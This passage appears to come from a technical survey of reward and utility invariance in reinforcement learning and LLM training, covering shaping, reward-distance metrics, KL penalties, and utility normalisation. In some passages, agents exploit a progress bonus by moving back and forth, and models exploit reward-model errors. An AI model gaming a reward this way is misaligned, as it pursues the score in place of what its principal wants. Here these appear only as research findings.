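Researchers also use rewards to compare agents, and these comparisons need their own invariance test. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen ask when such comparisons still hold after moving from one formal version of reinforcement learning to another. Suppose one version allows any whole-number reward and another allows only even numbers. We can run an agent built for the first version in the second by halving each reward before the agent receives it. If one agent outperforms another in the first version, it still does after the conversion. The conversion also preserves ratios, such as one agent scoring at least twice as much as another.

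Other differences between versions matter more. Alexander and Pedersen compare four versions, which differ in whether agents can act randomly and whether environments can respond randomly. Five of the 12 possible conversions from one version to another exist, and no two versions convert in both directions. The proofs that the other seven are impossible rely on randomness, which can produce infinitely many rising levels of performance below a fixed ceiling, while whole-number scores can't. These proofs assume whole-number rewards, and whether the result holds for fractions is an open question.

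### Shaping can still change what a system learns

The ranking theorem describes which policies are better, but not which one training will find. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids that gave a task reward only at the goal. Each agent saw only a small area around itself. In one of the two tasks, a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way, and stepping into the lava ended the attempt.

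In the lava task, agents given a shaping potential based on the shortest path around obstacles learned faster than agents without shaping. With a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, agents did no better than those without shaping, and more than twice as many died in the lava early in training. Those deaths follow from the formula, because the potential is negative during the task and zero once it ends, so any ending, including death, brings a bonus. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential adds about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. These bonuses balance out over a whole attempt, so stepping into the lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the bonus at each step.

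Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewards progress but doesn't penalize retreat. An agent can collect it indefinitely by moving back and forth between two cells, which yields about 2.0 in discounted reward, comparable to what it gets for reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task. Such a bonus is risky because, as Ng and colleagues proved, any added reward that isn't a form of potential shaping changes the best policy in some task.

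A difference between reward functions can thus change the trained system without reflecting anything about what the principal wants. The choice of potential is an engineering decision, even when the agent's survival depends on it.

### What the data reveal, and what the task requires

A learning system can't tell apart reward functions that would produce the same data. Skalse and colleagues give a general way to check whether this matters for a given use of the reward function. They sort all reward functions into groups in two ways, and call each sorting an *invariance partition*. The first partition groups functions that even unlimited data from a given source could not distinguish. The second groups functions that give the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. The system may learn any function that shares a group with the true one in the first partition, so learning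 is safe when every group in the first partition fits inside a single group in the second.

Suppose the data consist of demonstrations by someone who always goes to the shop before delivering. The reward functions that assign 5 and −5 to immediate delivery produce the same demonstrations, so they belong to the same data group. They also have the same best policy, so these data are enough for a robot that only needs to learn that policy, but not for one that must also rank the alternatives.

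The table gives the results for several data sources, assuming the robot will act in the same environment and people behave as modeled.

| Unlimited data from | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect | Enough to find the best policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with a known noise scale | Rewards for impossible moves | Yes | Yes |
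| Noisy comparisons of complete runs, with a known noise scale | Shaping with equal potentials at every start; rewards for moves the system can never reach | Yes | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same, plus positive scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations by someone who chooses better actions more often | Shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrations by someone who uses all the best actions and no others | Anything that keeps the same actions best | Yes | Almost never |
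| Error-free comparisons | At least positive scaling, and in some environments many changes that preserve only order | Not if chance affects the results | Not in general |

Noisy comparisons of short stretches of a run reveal the most about the reward because someone can compare a single move with no move, and how often they prefer the move gives its reward. Comparisons of complete runs don't provide this information because shaping changes the total reward of every run from the same start by the same amount. If the noise scale is unknown, so is the unit of reward, as it was for the Bradley-Terry model, but changing the unit doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

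According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), economists showed in 2002 that an expert's demonstrated behaviour determines a reward function only up to a potential for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this type of result from small, finite problems to much more general sets of states and actions.

Skalse and Abate also examine what happens when the system's model of the demonstrator is wrong. If the system assumes the wrong level of randomness, it learns the right reward function at the wrong scale, which preserves the ranking. For the two standard models of a demonstrator who is imperfect but tends towards better actions, this is the only error guaranteed to preserve it. If the system assumes perfect demonstrations, no error is guaranteed to do so. This is a serious limitation, because real people discount the future and respond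 to risk in ways that the standard models leave out.

### When the environment changes

Potential shaping depends on the discount factor, and S′-redistribution depends on the probability of each next state. A change to the reward function that was harmless in training can therefore become harmful when the AI system is deployed in a different environment.

If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the original rewards favour immediate delivery over going to the shop, by 5 to 4, while the shaped rewards in the table favour the shop, by 7 to 3. A change in the odds can also matter. Suppose the robot learned rewards of 0 for the front door and 20 for the neighbour, when the true rewards are 12 and 8. While the two outcomes are equally likely, the mistake has no effect. If a new map gets the robot to the front door 90% of the time, and the discount factor is still 0.9, the true value of going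 to the shop rises to 0.9 × 11.6 = 10.44, but the robot calculates 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and delivers the parcel without the part.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is a general problem. If the odds change even slightly, some of the reward functions that fit the original data are as far apart as possible in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes at all, provided the system's actions have some effect on what happens.

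The result about odds depends on letting the reward for an action vary with where the action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution isn't possible. Skalse and colleagues also suggest reducing the ambiguity by collecting data in several environments. In the delivery example, demonstrations with both maps could reveal that the principal cares about the front door.

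Whether a difference between reward functions is meaningful depends on the environment the system will act in. The difference between (12, 8) and (0, 20) reflects a preference the principal has, even in an environment where none of the robot's actions could reveal it.

### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

We often want to know how wrong a learned reward function is, not just whether it is equivalent to the true one. Subtracting one function's raw numbers from the other's is as unreliable here as it was for utilities. For example, if we multiply the delivery rewards by 1/1,000 and by −1/1,000, the two resulting reward functions differ by at most 0.02 but rank all policies in opposite orders.

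Before 2020, researchers usually tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and checking how well that policy did on the true reward. This takes a lot of compute, and a poor score may be caused by the training rather than the learned reward. A good score can also mislead, for example when the system ranks the best option first but puts the others in the wrong order.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a direct comparison called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential shaping by replacing each reward with

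R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, so it also subtracts Φ(s) from their average, and taking away that average cancels it. The term for s′ does the same for the potential on arrival, and the last term removes a constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

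Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which an agent has to get around a wall. Two reward functions, one learned from comparisons and one from reward labels, were within an EPIC distance of 0.1 of the true reward, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Two others, learned from demonstrations, were at least 0.4 away, and agents trained on them did badly. The pattern held in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

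A reward function designed to fool the method matched the true one except for a larger reward at a false goal that random exploration rarely reached. Its distance from the true function was only 0.017 when measured on random behaviour, although agents trained on it failed. Adding an expert's behaviour to the random data raised the distance to 0.397. No method of this kind can detect an error in a part of the environment that it never samples.

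EPIC also has the opposite problem, because it combines states at random and so evaluates moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Such moves don't appear in a learned reward function's training data, so the scores it gives them are arbitrary. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to sample next states that are at least close to possible. DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did in two simulated tasks, one with several moving agents and one with a robotic arm.

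### Standardise, divide, compare

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions, based on the full ranking theorem. Each distance is calculated in three steps.

The first step replaces all reward functions that differ only by shaping or S′-redistribution with a single representative. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, work out the value V(s) of following it from each state, and replace each reward with the expected value of

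R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).

The result shows how much better or worse an action is than following the fixed policy. The second step divides all these numbers by their overall size, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. The third step measures the distance between the two results.

In the delivery example, suppose the fixed policy is to deliver immediately. Under the original rewards, the depot is then worth 5 and the shop 10. The reward for going to the shop becomes 0 − 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, the reward for waiting becomes 0 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, and the rewards for both deliveries become 0. The table leaves out the delivery from the shop, which is 0 in every row, and halves the final distance so that it runs from 0 to 1.

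| Reward function | Deliver, shop, wait: standardised | After dividing by size | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 4, −0.5) | (0, 0.99, −0.12) | 0 |
| Shaped | (0, 4, −0.5) | (0, 0.99, −0.12) | 0 |
| Original, doubled | (0, 8, −1) | (0, 0.99, −0.12) | 0 |
| Delivery with the part pays 9, not 10 | (0, 3.1, −0.5) | (0, 0.99, −0.16) | 0.02 |
| Delivery with the part pays 5, not 10 | (0, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.71, −0.71) | 0.90 |
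| Original times −1/1,000 | (0, −0.004, 0.0005) | (0, −0.99, 0.12) | 1 |

If the reward for delivering with the part were 5, a robot would skip the shop. Under the original rewards, it would then get 5 instead of 9. This loss of 4 is its *regret*, which is 44% of the gap between the best policy, which gets 9, and the worst, which gets 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances limit regret from both sides. Write J₁ for a policy's value under the true reward R₁, and suppose that the learned reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

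J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. So if the distance is small, switching from π₁ to π₂ can lose only a small share of what is at stake. The lower bound has the same form, with a smaller constant, and guarantees that for some pair of policies the loss is at least that large. A large distance is therefore never a false alarm. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. These factors can be substantial, so a distance of 0.90 doesn't mean that the system will lose 90% of the available value.

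EPIC has an upper bound on regret, but the bound is proportional to the size of the rewards. Rewards can be huge even when all policies have nearly the same value, and the bound is then little guide to the share of value lost. EPIC also has no lower bound. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could have one in every environment, because an environment might move the system to random states whatever it does, making all policies equally good. STARC avoids this problem by calculating a separate distance for each environment, which is always 0 in an environment like that. DARD also accounts for the environment, but Skalse and colleagues construct two reward functions that differ only on impossible moves and still have a nonzero DARD distance. Nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD.

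Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured size in the same way. A different measure of size raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, even though the two versions are interchangeable in theory.

In a test with a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples, and the results were less reassuring. This version of the distance runs from 0 to 2. They estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy at about 0.90, although it is really 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. The order is right, which is enough for choosing between candidates. But someone with only one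 learned reward function and an estimate of 0.90 could not tell whether the function was perfect or badly wrong.

### Later work, and what the distances leave out

STARC needs the value of a fixed policy in every state, which can take nearly as much computation as training a new policy. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) objects that this defeats much of the purpose of a direct comparison, and instead adapts EPIC's approach to data that cover few of the possible moves between states. In a 10 × 10 grid, for example, there are at least 10,000 pairs of states, but a robot that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 different moves. The paper's distance was better than EPIC and DARD at recognising that two reward functions came from the same agent, but it lacks STARC's two-sided guarantee.

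All these methods need something to compare the learned reward with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for datasets that contain the true rewards. Outside benchmarks, we don't have the principal's true reward function, since that is what we are trying to learn, so we can mostly only compare learned functions with one another. Gleave and colleagues suggest looking for clusters among them, reasoning that several methods are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a mistaken model of how people choose.

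Work from 2026 applies the same ideas to language models, treating the prompt as the starting state. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and this constant is like a starting potential. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that, depending on these constants, differences between prompts can account for almost any share of the variation in a reward model's scores. Ratings of individual responses, unlike comparisons, help determine the constants. As a result, a low average reward on a prompt doesn't show that the prompt is difficult unless the rewards for different prompts share a common range (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

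AI systems now also write reward functions. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes automatically checking these for terms that aren't potential shaping, mistakes in how a task ends, and cycles that a system could exploit. Such checks could catch the bonus that kept agents moving back and forth, but not a valid potential that leads inexperienced agents into lava.

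EPIC, DARD and STARC all discard scale before comparing reward functions. If everything at stake for a principal really doubles, the distance between her old and new reward functions is 0, just as it would be if someone had only rewritten the old one in units half the size. This is correct for a system that only ranks its own policies by their return, because doubling the rewards doesn't change the ranking. But developers commonly also penalise a language model during training for moving too far from its starting point, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* notes that rescaling the rewards then changes their weight relative to the penalty.

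## When does the unit of one principal's utility matter?

A system that only maximises one expected utility makes the same choices in any unit. The unit matters when the system compares that utility with something a developer fixed separately, such as a penalty, a cost or a threshold. Doubling the utilities then doubles one side of the comparison and leaves the other unchanged.

### A penalty for straying from a reference model

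When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the same model as it was before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising the average over prompts x and responses y of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved:

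KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y given x) × log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)).

The penalty is 0 when the two models agree, and it grows as they move apart. The weight β sets how much reward the developer will give up to keep them close. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is needed partly because a model that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps responses varied, so the model doesn't settle on a single high-scoring answer.

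The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewards enter only after division by β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two responses. Training then makes the odds in favour of the better one e^(gap/β) to 1.

| Reward gap | Penalty weight β | Probability of the better response |
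|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 73% |

Doubling the rewards changes the trained model unless β doubles too. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading, doubling the rewards by mistake is like counting the same evidence twice. Moving the zero point still has no effect, because Z(x) absorbs any constant added to all the rewards for one prompt.

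The KL divergence has no unit, so β must have the same unit as reward, like the dimensional constants in Nebel's account of welfare. "β = 1" is therefore incomplete without a unit, just as a price of 1 is incomplete without a currency.

The unit can also change unintentionally. Bradley-Terry training usually sets the noise scale to 1, so rewards are in units of the annotators' inconsistency. Suppose a developer replaces hurried annotators with careful ones who want the same things but are half as inconsistent. The learned reward gaps double, and if β stays the same, the probability of the better response in the example rises from 73% to 88%. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem because it has the same objective.

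*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) describes another accidental change. When a language model rarely solves a problem, developers may give it hints during training so that it produces more successes to learn from. If the hints make every rewarded response α times as common and nobody corrects for this, the effect is the same as multiplying the reward by α. The penalty doesn't change, so its strength relative to the reward falls to 1/α of what the developer chose, and changing the learning rate can't restore it.

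Kim and Barke simulated this on a task simple enough for exact calculation, with α between 1/16 and 64. When α was above 1, the objective that training actually maximised kept rising, while the developer's stated objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. Someone who watched only the first curve would have missed the decline. When α was below 1, the strong penalty held the reward down. The runs with α above 1 reached a higher raw reward, which some developers might prefer, but nobody had chosen that trade-off.

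One way to avoid the problem is to fix the distance from the pretrained model instead of β, the weight of the penalty on that distance. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The target has no unit, so if the rewards double, β doubles too and the policy stays the same. Whitfill and Slocum note that a penalty is equivalent to some limit on the distance. This is also why it is enough for Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, to learn a utility function without its unit. Without the unit, we still know the set of policies that different values of β would produce, but not which policy a particular β will produce.

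The problem is older than language models. Soft actor-critic, a method for training simulated robots and other agents, rewards an agent for acting unpredictably as well as for doing its task. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that when the task rewards were small, the agent acted almost at random and learned little. The scale of the reward was the only setting that needed tuning for each task. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) explains that how much the agent explores depends on the ratio between the weight on unpredictability and the scale of the reward.

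### The cost of asking

Suppose an assistant is booking a train and is 80% sure that its principal wants the early one. Booking the wrong train would lower her utility by 3, so a reliable answer from her would avoid an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the developer has set the penalty for interrupting her at 1, the assistant guesses. Then someone rewrites her utilities in a unit half the size but leaves the penalty at 1. The expected loss from guessing is now 1.2, so the assistant asks, although nothing about the principal or the trip has changed.

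Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that see a reward only if they pay a fixed cost c to observe it. The best agent pays whenever it expects the information to be worth more than c. That value is hard to calculate, because one observation seldom changes which option looks best, and an agent that considers only the next observation stops paying too early. One of their approximations sets the number of times to observe the reward for an action in a given situation at

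k × (attempts remaining) × (value of knowing the reward) / c,

where k is a number that makes the agent more or less eager to ask. If all the rewards double and c stays the same, the agent pays for twice as many observations. The exception is information that cannot affect any choice. Every game of chess begins from the same board, so learning the reward for reaching that board is worth nothing in any unit.

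Generating another response is also a kind of asking. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each response as a closed box that costs c to open and contains an unknown reward. If we know how the rewards are distributed, the best rule is to stop once the best reward so far reaches a level τ at which

the average amount by which a new reward exceeds τ (counting 0 when it falls short) = c.

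For example, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.02, then τ is 0.8 and the system generates five responses on average. If the rewards run from 0 to 2 and c stays at 0.02, τ rises to about 1.72, or 0.86 on the old scale, and the average number of responses to about seven.

### Thresholds

An assistant might refuse any request whose expected harm exceeds 5. A request with a 10% chance of causing a harm of 40 has an expected harm of 4, so the assistant helps. If the unit were half the size, the same harm would be measured as 80 and the expected harm as 8, so the assistant would refuse.

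A threshold for a level of utility depends on the zero point as well as the unit. If a system accepts any plan with a utility of at least 7, adding 10 to every utility makes it accept plans that used to score −3.

Fixed thresholds work badly for reward models, because typical scores differ widely from prompt to prompt. Kalayci and colleagues therefore define "good enough" separately for each prompt, as the 99th percentile of the rewards that the language model's responses would get. They estimate the chance that a user would accept a response with reward v, when the benchmark is κ, as

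2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), or 1 if v is above κ.

The developer can set the system to stop at a chosen acceptance rate, such as 90%. In tests with 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, stopping at target rates of 75% and above took 15–35% fewer responses than best-of-N selection of the same quality.

The percentile does not depend on the unit of reward, but the acceptance rate does. A response 1 unit below the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 54%. If we double all the rewards, the response is 2 units below and the rate falls to 24%. The formula for the acceptance rate is right only if a gap of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, as in a Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale of 1. If a developer scales up the reward model's scores for some other purpose, the system will accept responses below the benchmark less often, and scaling the scores down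 will have the opposite effect.

### The speed of training

Even without a penalty, the unit can affect training. Common methods change a language model's parameters in proportion to the reward, so doubling the rewards doubles each step unless the learning rate is halved. According to Kim and Barke, the larger steps change how fast and how stably training proceeds but not what it aims at.

The important quantity is the variance of the rewards across the responses that the language model is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

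(variance)^(−1/3).

Multiplying the rewards by c multiplies their variance by c². Halving the rewards therefore quarters the variance and, other things equal, multiplies this minimum time by about 1.6.

Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on one scale before testing them, so that differences in unit would not determine the results. The models' variance still ranged from 0.11 to 0.63. After one pass through the training data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own responses. The comparison covered only a handful of reward models, including the one with a perfect ranking and squeezed rewards, which helps explain the negative correlation. The average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

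The spread also depends on which language model is learning, because a reward model may separate one model's likely responses well and another's hardly at all. In another experiment, the best reward model differed between language models. High variance alone was not enough. The reward model with the highest variance for every language model produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise as much.

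A multiplier is a change of unit only if it is the same for every response. In one of Kim and Barke's simulations, hints favoured responses with a reward of 0.5 over those with a reward of 1. Training then behaved as if the rewards were 2.15 and 0.46 respectively, and settled on the worse responses. Adjusting the learning rate or penalty weight can't correct this, because the order of the rewards has changed.

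### Converting the other quantities

A change of unit requires converting everything the system compares with the utility. If the new utilities are au + b, the other settings change as follows.

| Setting | Value in the new unit |
|---|---|
| Penalty weight β | aβ |
| Cost c of a question or another response | ac |
| Threshold t for a difference, such as harm compared with doing nothing | at |
| Threshold t for a level of utility | at + b |
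| Limit on KL divergence, or a percentile | unchanged |
| Learning rate, if nothing else normalises the rewards | divided by a |

A developer can find a by scoring the same outcomes with the old and new functions and comparing the gaps between outcomes. If a gap of 1 has become 2 and a gap of 3 has become 6, then a is 2. If different pairs of outcomes give different values of a, the two functions represent different preferences, and no conversion will make them match. But getting the same value for every pair doesn't prove that only the unit has changed.

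### When the stakes really change

Suppose the train now takes the principal to a job interview, so a wrong booking would be twice as bad for her, while a question takes no more of her time than before. The answer would add 1.2 to her expected utility and the interruption would still subtract 1, so the assistant should ask.

| Situation | Value of the answer | Cost of asking | Does the assistant ask? | Is that right? |
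|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trip | 0.6 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Unit halved, cost converted | 1.2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Unit halved, cost left alone | 1.2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Stakes doubled, cost left alone | 1.2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Stakes doubled, cost "converted" | 1.2 | 2 | No | No |

The third and fourth rows contain the same numbers, but the assistant is right in only one of them. If a developer automatically doubles the cost when the utilities double, the assistant will guess even when guessing has become more dangerous.

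A single gap in utility has no size of its own, so the stakes double only relative to something else, in this case an interruption. At first, a wrong booking was as bad as three interruptions, and before the interview it is as bad as six. The principal's choices can reveal this change, because she would once have accepted at most a 1/3 chance of a wrong booking to avoid an interruption, and now she would accept at most a 1/6 chance. If interruptions had also become twice as bad, the ratio would still be 3, and none of her choices would change.

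This suggests that a better remedy than conversion is to treat the interruption as another outcome in the principal's utility function and learn its value in the same way. A change of unit then converts that value automatically, and a real change in the stakes does not affect it.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to language model agents, which weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 "utility points" when questions were heavily penalised. That figure has a unit too, so it means little without the values that the test gave to successes and questions.

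Rules that don't use units are safe from conversion mistakes, but they can miss real changes in utility. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) subtracts a penalty for asking a question from the amount of information a robot expects to get from the answer, and the robot stops asking when the result is negative for every question. Changing the unit of utility doesn't change the amount of information, but the rule also gives no extra weight to information that would prevent a serious mistake.

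*CAPTURE* (2026) studies personal assistants that must decide whether an apparent change in a user's preferences is genuine. Its stated unit is one wrong decision, which always counts as a loss of 1. The assistant should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. If we apply this rule to the train, an interruption counts as 1/3 of a mistake, so the assistant's 20% chance of error is too low to justify a question. Before the interview, an interruption counts as 1/6 of a mistake, so a 20% chance of error is high enough. The rule gives the right result both times, but only if someone lowers the loss assigned to an interruption when the stakes rise.

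A fixed limit on KL divergence has the same weakness. If better responses become twice as valuable, the limit still holds the model at the same distance from the reference. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the limit is for. If it guards against errors in the reward model, and those errors have doubled too, the distance should stay the same, which means doubling β. But if it is meant to keep responses varied, and variety is worth no more than before, β should stay the same and the model should move further from the reference. The penalty usually serves both purposes, so the right adjustment may lie between leaving β alone and doubling it.

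## How can utilities in different units be put on one scale?

Sometimes a system has to compare one utility function with another. Suppose an assistant must choose between options a, b and c, and is unsure what its principal wants. Her utilities for the three options may be u = (1, 0, 0), which means she wants a and is indifferent between b and c. Or they may be v = (0, 1, 0.5), which means she likes b best and c second. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.52 to u and 0.48 to v.

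A natural way to combine the two functions is to average them, weighted by credence, but this requires an exchange rate between their units, which neither function provides. With the current numbers, a scores 0.52 and b scores 0.48, so the assistant picks a. Replacing v with (0, 2, 1), which represents the same preferences, raises b's score to 0.96, so the assistant picks b. The assistant should choose b if one unit of v is worth more than 0.52/0.48 (about 1.08) units of u, and a if it is worth less.

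### Six rules and two answers

Someone who is unsure which of two moral theories is true faces the same problem. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, 2020) studies rules for normalising functions. Each rule picks one statistical feature of a function, such as its range, and rescales every function until that feature has the same size. The table applies the paper's six rules to the example. The score of a is 0.52 divided by the feature's size in u, and the score of b is 0.48 divided by its size in v.

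| Feature set to 1 | Size in u | Size in v | Score of a | Score of b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range (best minus worst) | 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | a |
| Best minus average | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.78 | 0.96 | b |
| Average minus worst | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.56 | 0.96 | a |
| Standard deviation (square root of the variance) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.18 | b |
| Average gap between two options | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.72 | a |
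| Average distance from the median | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.56 | 1.44 | a |

The table leaves out c, which the assistant should never choose because b is at least as good under both functions. Yet c affects the result, since without it u and v become mirror images and all six rules pick a. Listing an option twice can also change the result. The best-minus-average rule switches to a if a is listed twice, and the standard-deviation rule switches to a if b is listed twice.

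Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) draws on joint work with the same three philosophers. In it, he notes that irrelevant options can affect any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let a single utility function dictate the choice.

### Arguments for and against the rules

The simplest rule rescales each utility function so that its best and worst options differ by 1 in utility. The multiplier depends only on those two options, so adding duplicate options doesn't change it, and a function gets the same multiplier as its negative. Armstrong finds that this rule, though crude, has the best formal properties of the five he examines.

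Its weakness is that it ignores everything between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who has a murderer at her door and could save her family by lying. She is 99% sure of a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. Her other 1% is in a theory on which any lie is absolutely wrong. Once both ranges are scaled to 1, the lie is so bad on the second theory that her family's lives count for almost nothing in comparison. She must tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in that theory were 0.000001%. An assistant that used this rule could likewise be paralysed by a tiny chance that its principal regards some minor matter as absolute.

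Armstrong is most drawn to dividing each utility function by the gap between its best and average values. An agent with a single goal has to move the outcome from what random behaviour would produce to the best available, and this rule makes that improvement equally large for every function. But it gives rare disasters more weight than rare triumphs. Suppose nine of ten options are equally good and the tenth is worse by 1. The average is then 0.1 below the best, so the rule multiplies the function by 10. If the tenth option is better by 1, the average is 0.9 below the best and the multiplier is only about 1.1. The rare disaster here counts nine times as much as the equally rare triumph. Using the gap between average and worst reverses the bias. Sen described a version of that second rule in 1970 to show that the range rule was not the only one that looked fair.

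"Random behaviour" is also hard to define, since it depends on how we count options. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (Armstrong, 2019) replaces it with a random dictator. We draw one function at random, according to the credences, and choose the option it ranks highest. We then rescale each function so that the gap between its best option and its expected value under this lottery is 1. In the example, the gap before rescaling is 0.48 for u and 0.52 for v, so a wins by 1.08 to 0.92. Duplicate options no longer affect the result, and neither does c, because neither function ranks it first.

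The drawback, as Armstrong points out, is that the rule counts credence twice. The lottery often produces the option that a likely function ranks highest, so that function has a small gap and a large multiplier. The rule then weights the function by its credence again. With only a and b available and credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first function gets 81 times the weight of the second instead of 9 times.

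Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the standard deviation. They start from the idea that theories with equal credence should have an equal say in decisions, and make it precise in two ways:

- **Distance from indifference.** A function that gives every option the same number has no influence on the choice. We can therefore measure a function's say by its distance from the nearest flat function, which for u is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Making the ordinary straight-line distance equal for all functions amounts to equalising their standard deviations. Adding up the differences option by option leads to the median rule instead, and counting only the largest difference leads to the range rule.
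- **Voting power.** We can also ask what a function gains from a little extra credence. If the gain is a higher chance of changing the decision, the rule based on the average gap between two options makes it equal for all functions. If we also count how much better the new decision is by that function's standards, the standard-deviation rule does.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that the standard deviation is best because only it follows from both arguments. This result depends on how distance and voting power are measured, and they concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

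Armstrong's main worry about the standard deviation is that irrelevant information affects it. Suppose the assistant will see whether a proposal is in blue or black ink before it acts, and nobody cares which. A policy must then specify one action for each colour, and a random policy may do well with one and badly with the other. These results partly cancel, so the spread across policies shrinks, while the best, worst and average stay the same. If the ink colour comes up mainly in decisions that affect u, the rule gives u a larger multiplier for no good reason.

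We must also decide whether to normalise within each decision or across all the decisions that the system might face. Normalising within each decision can make the system's choices cyclic. Suppose the system gives equal credence to three utility functions, which rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. When only two options are available, every rule in the table gives all three functions the same gap between them, so the system picks the option that most of the functions prefer. It therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

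Normalising across decisions avoids this, and allows one decision to matter more than another. But it requires comparing the system's present options with everything else it might be offered.

Each of these rules treats a uniformly stronger preference as a change of scale. If we double every value of v, its multiplier halves and the choice stays the same. Normalising across decisions can still reflect that the principal cares more about one decision than about others, but not that she cares more about everything.

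### Do hypotheses deserve an equal say?

A normalisation rule may be a claim about how utilities really compare. It may instead be a fair way to limit the influence of very strong preferences, even real ones, or a convention for reaching a decision when no true comparison exists. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish these three aims without choosing between them, and disagree among themselves about whether an equal say is relevant to how utilities really compare.

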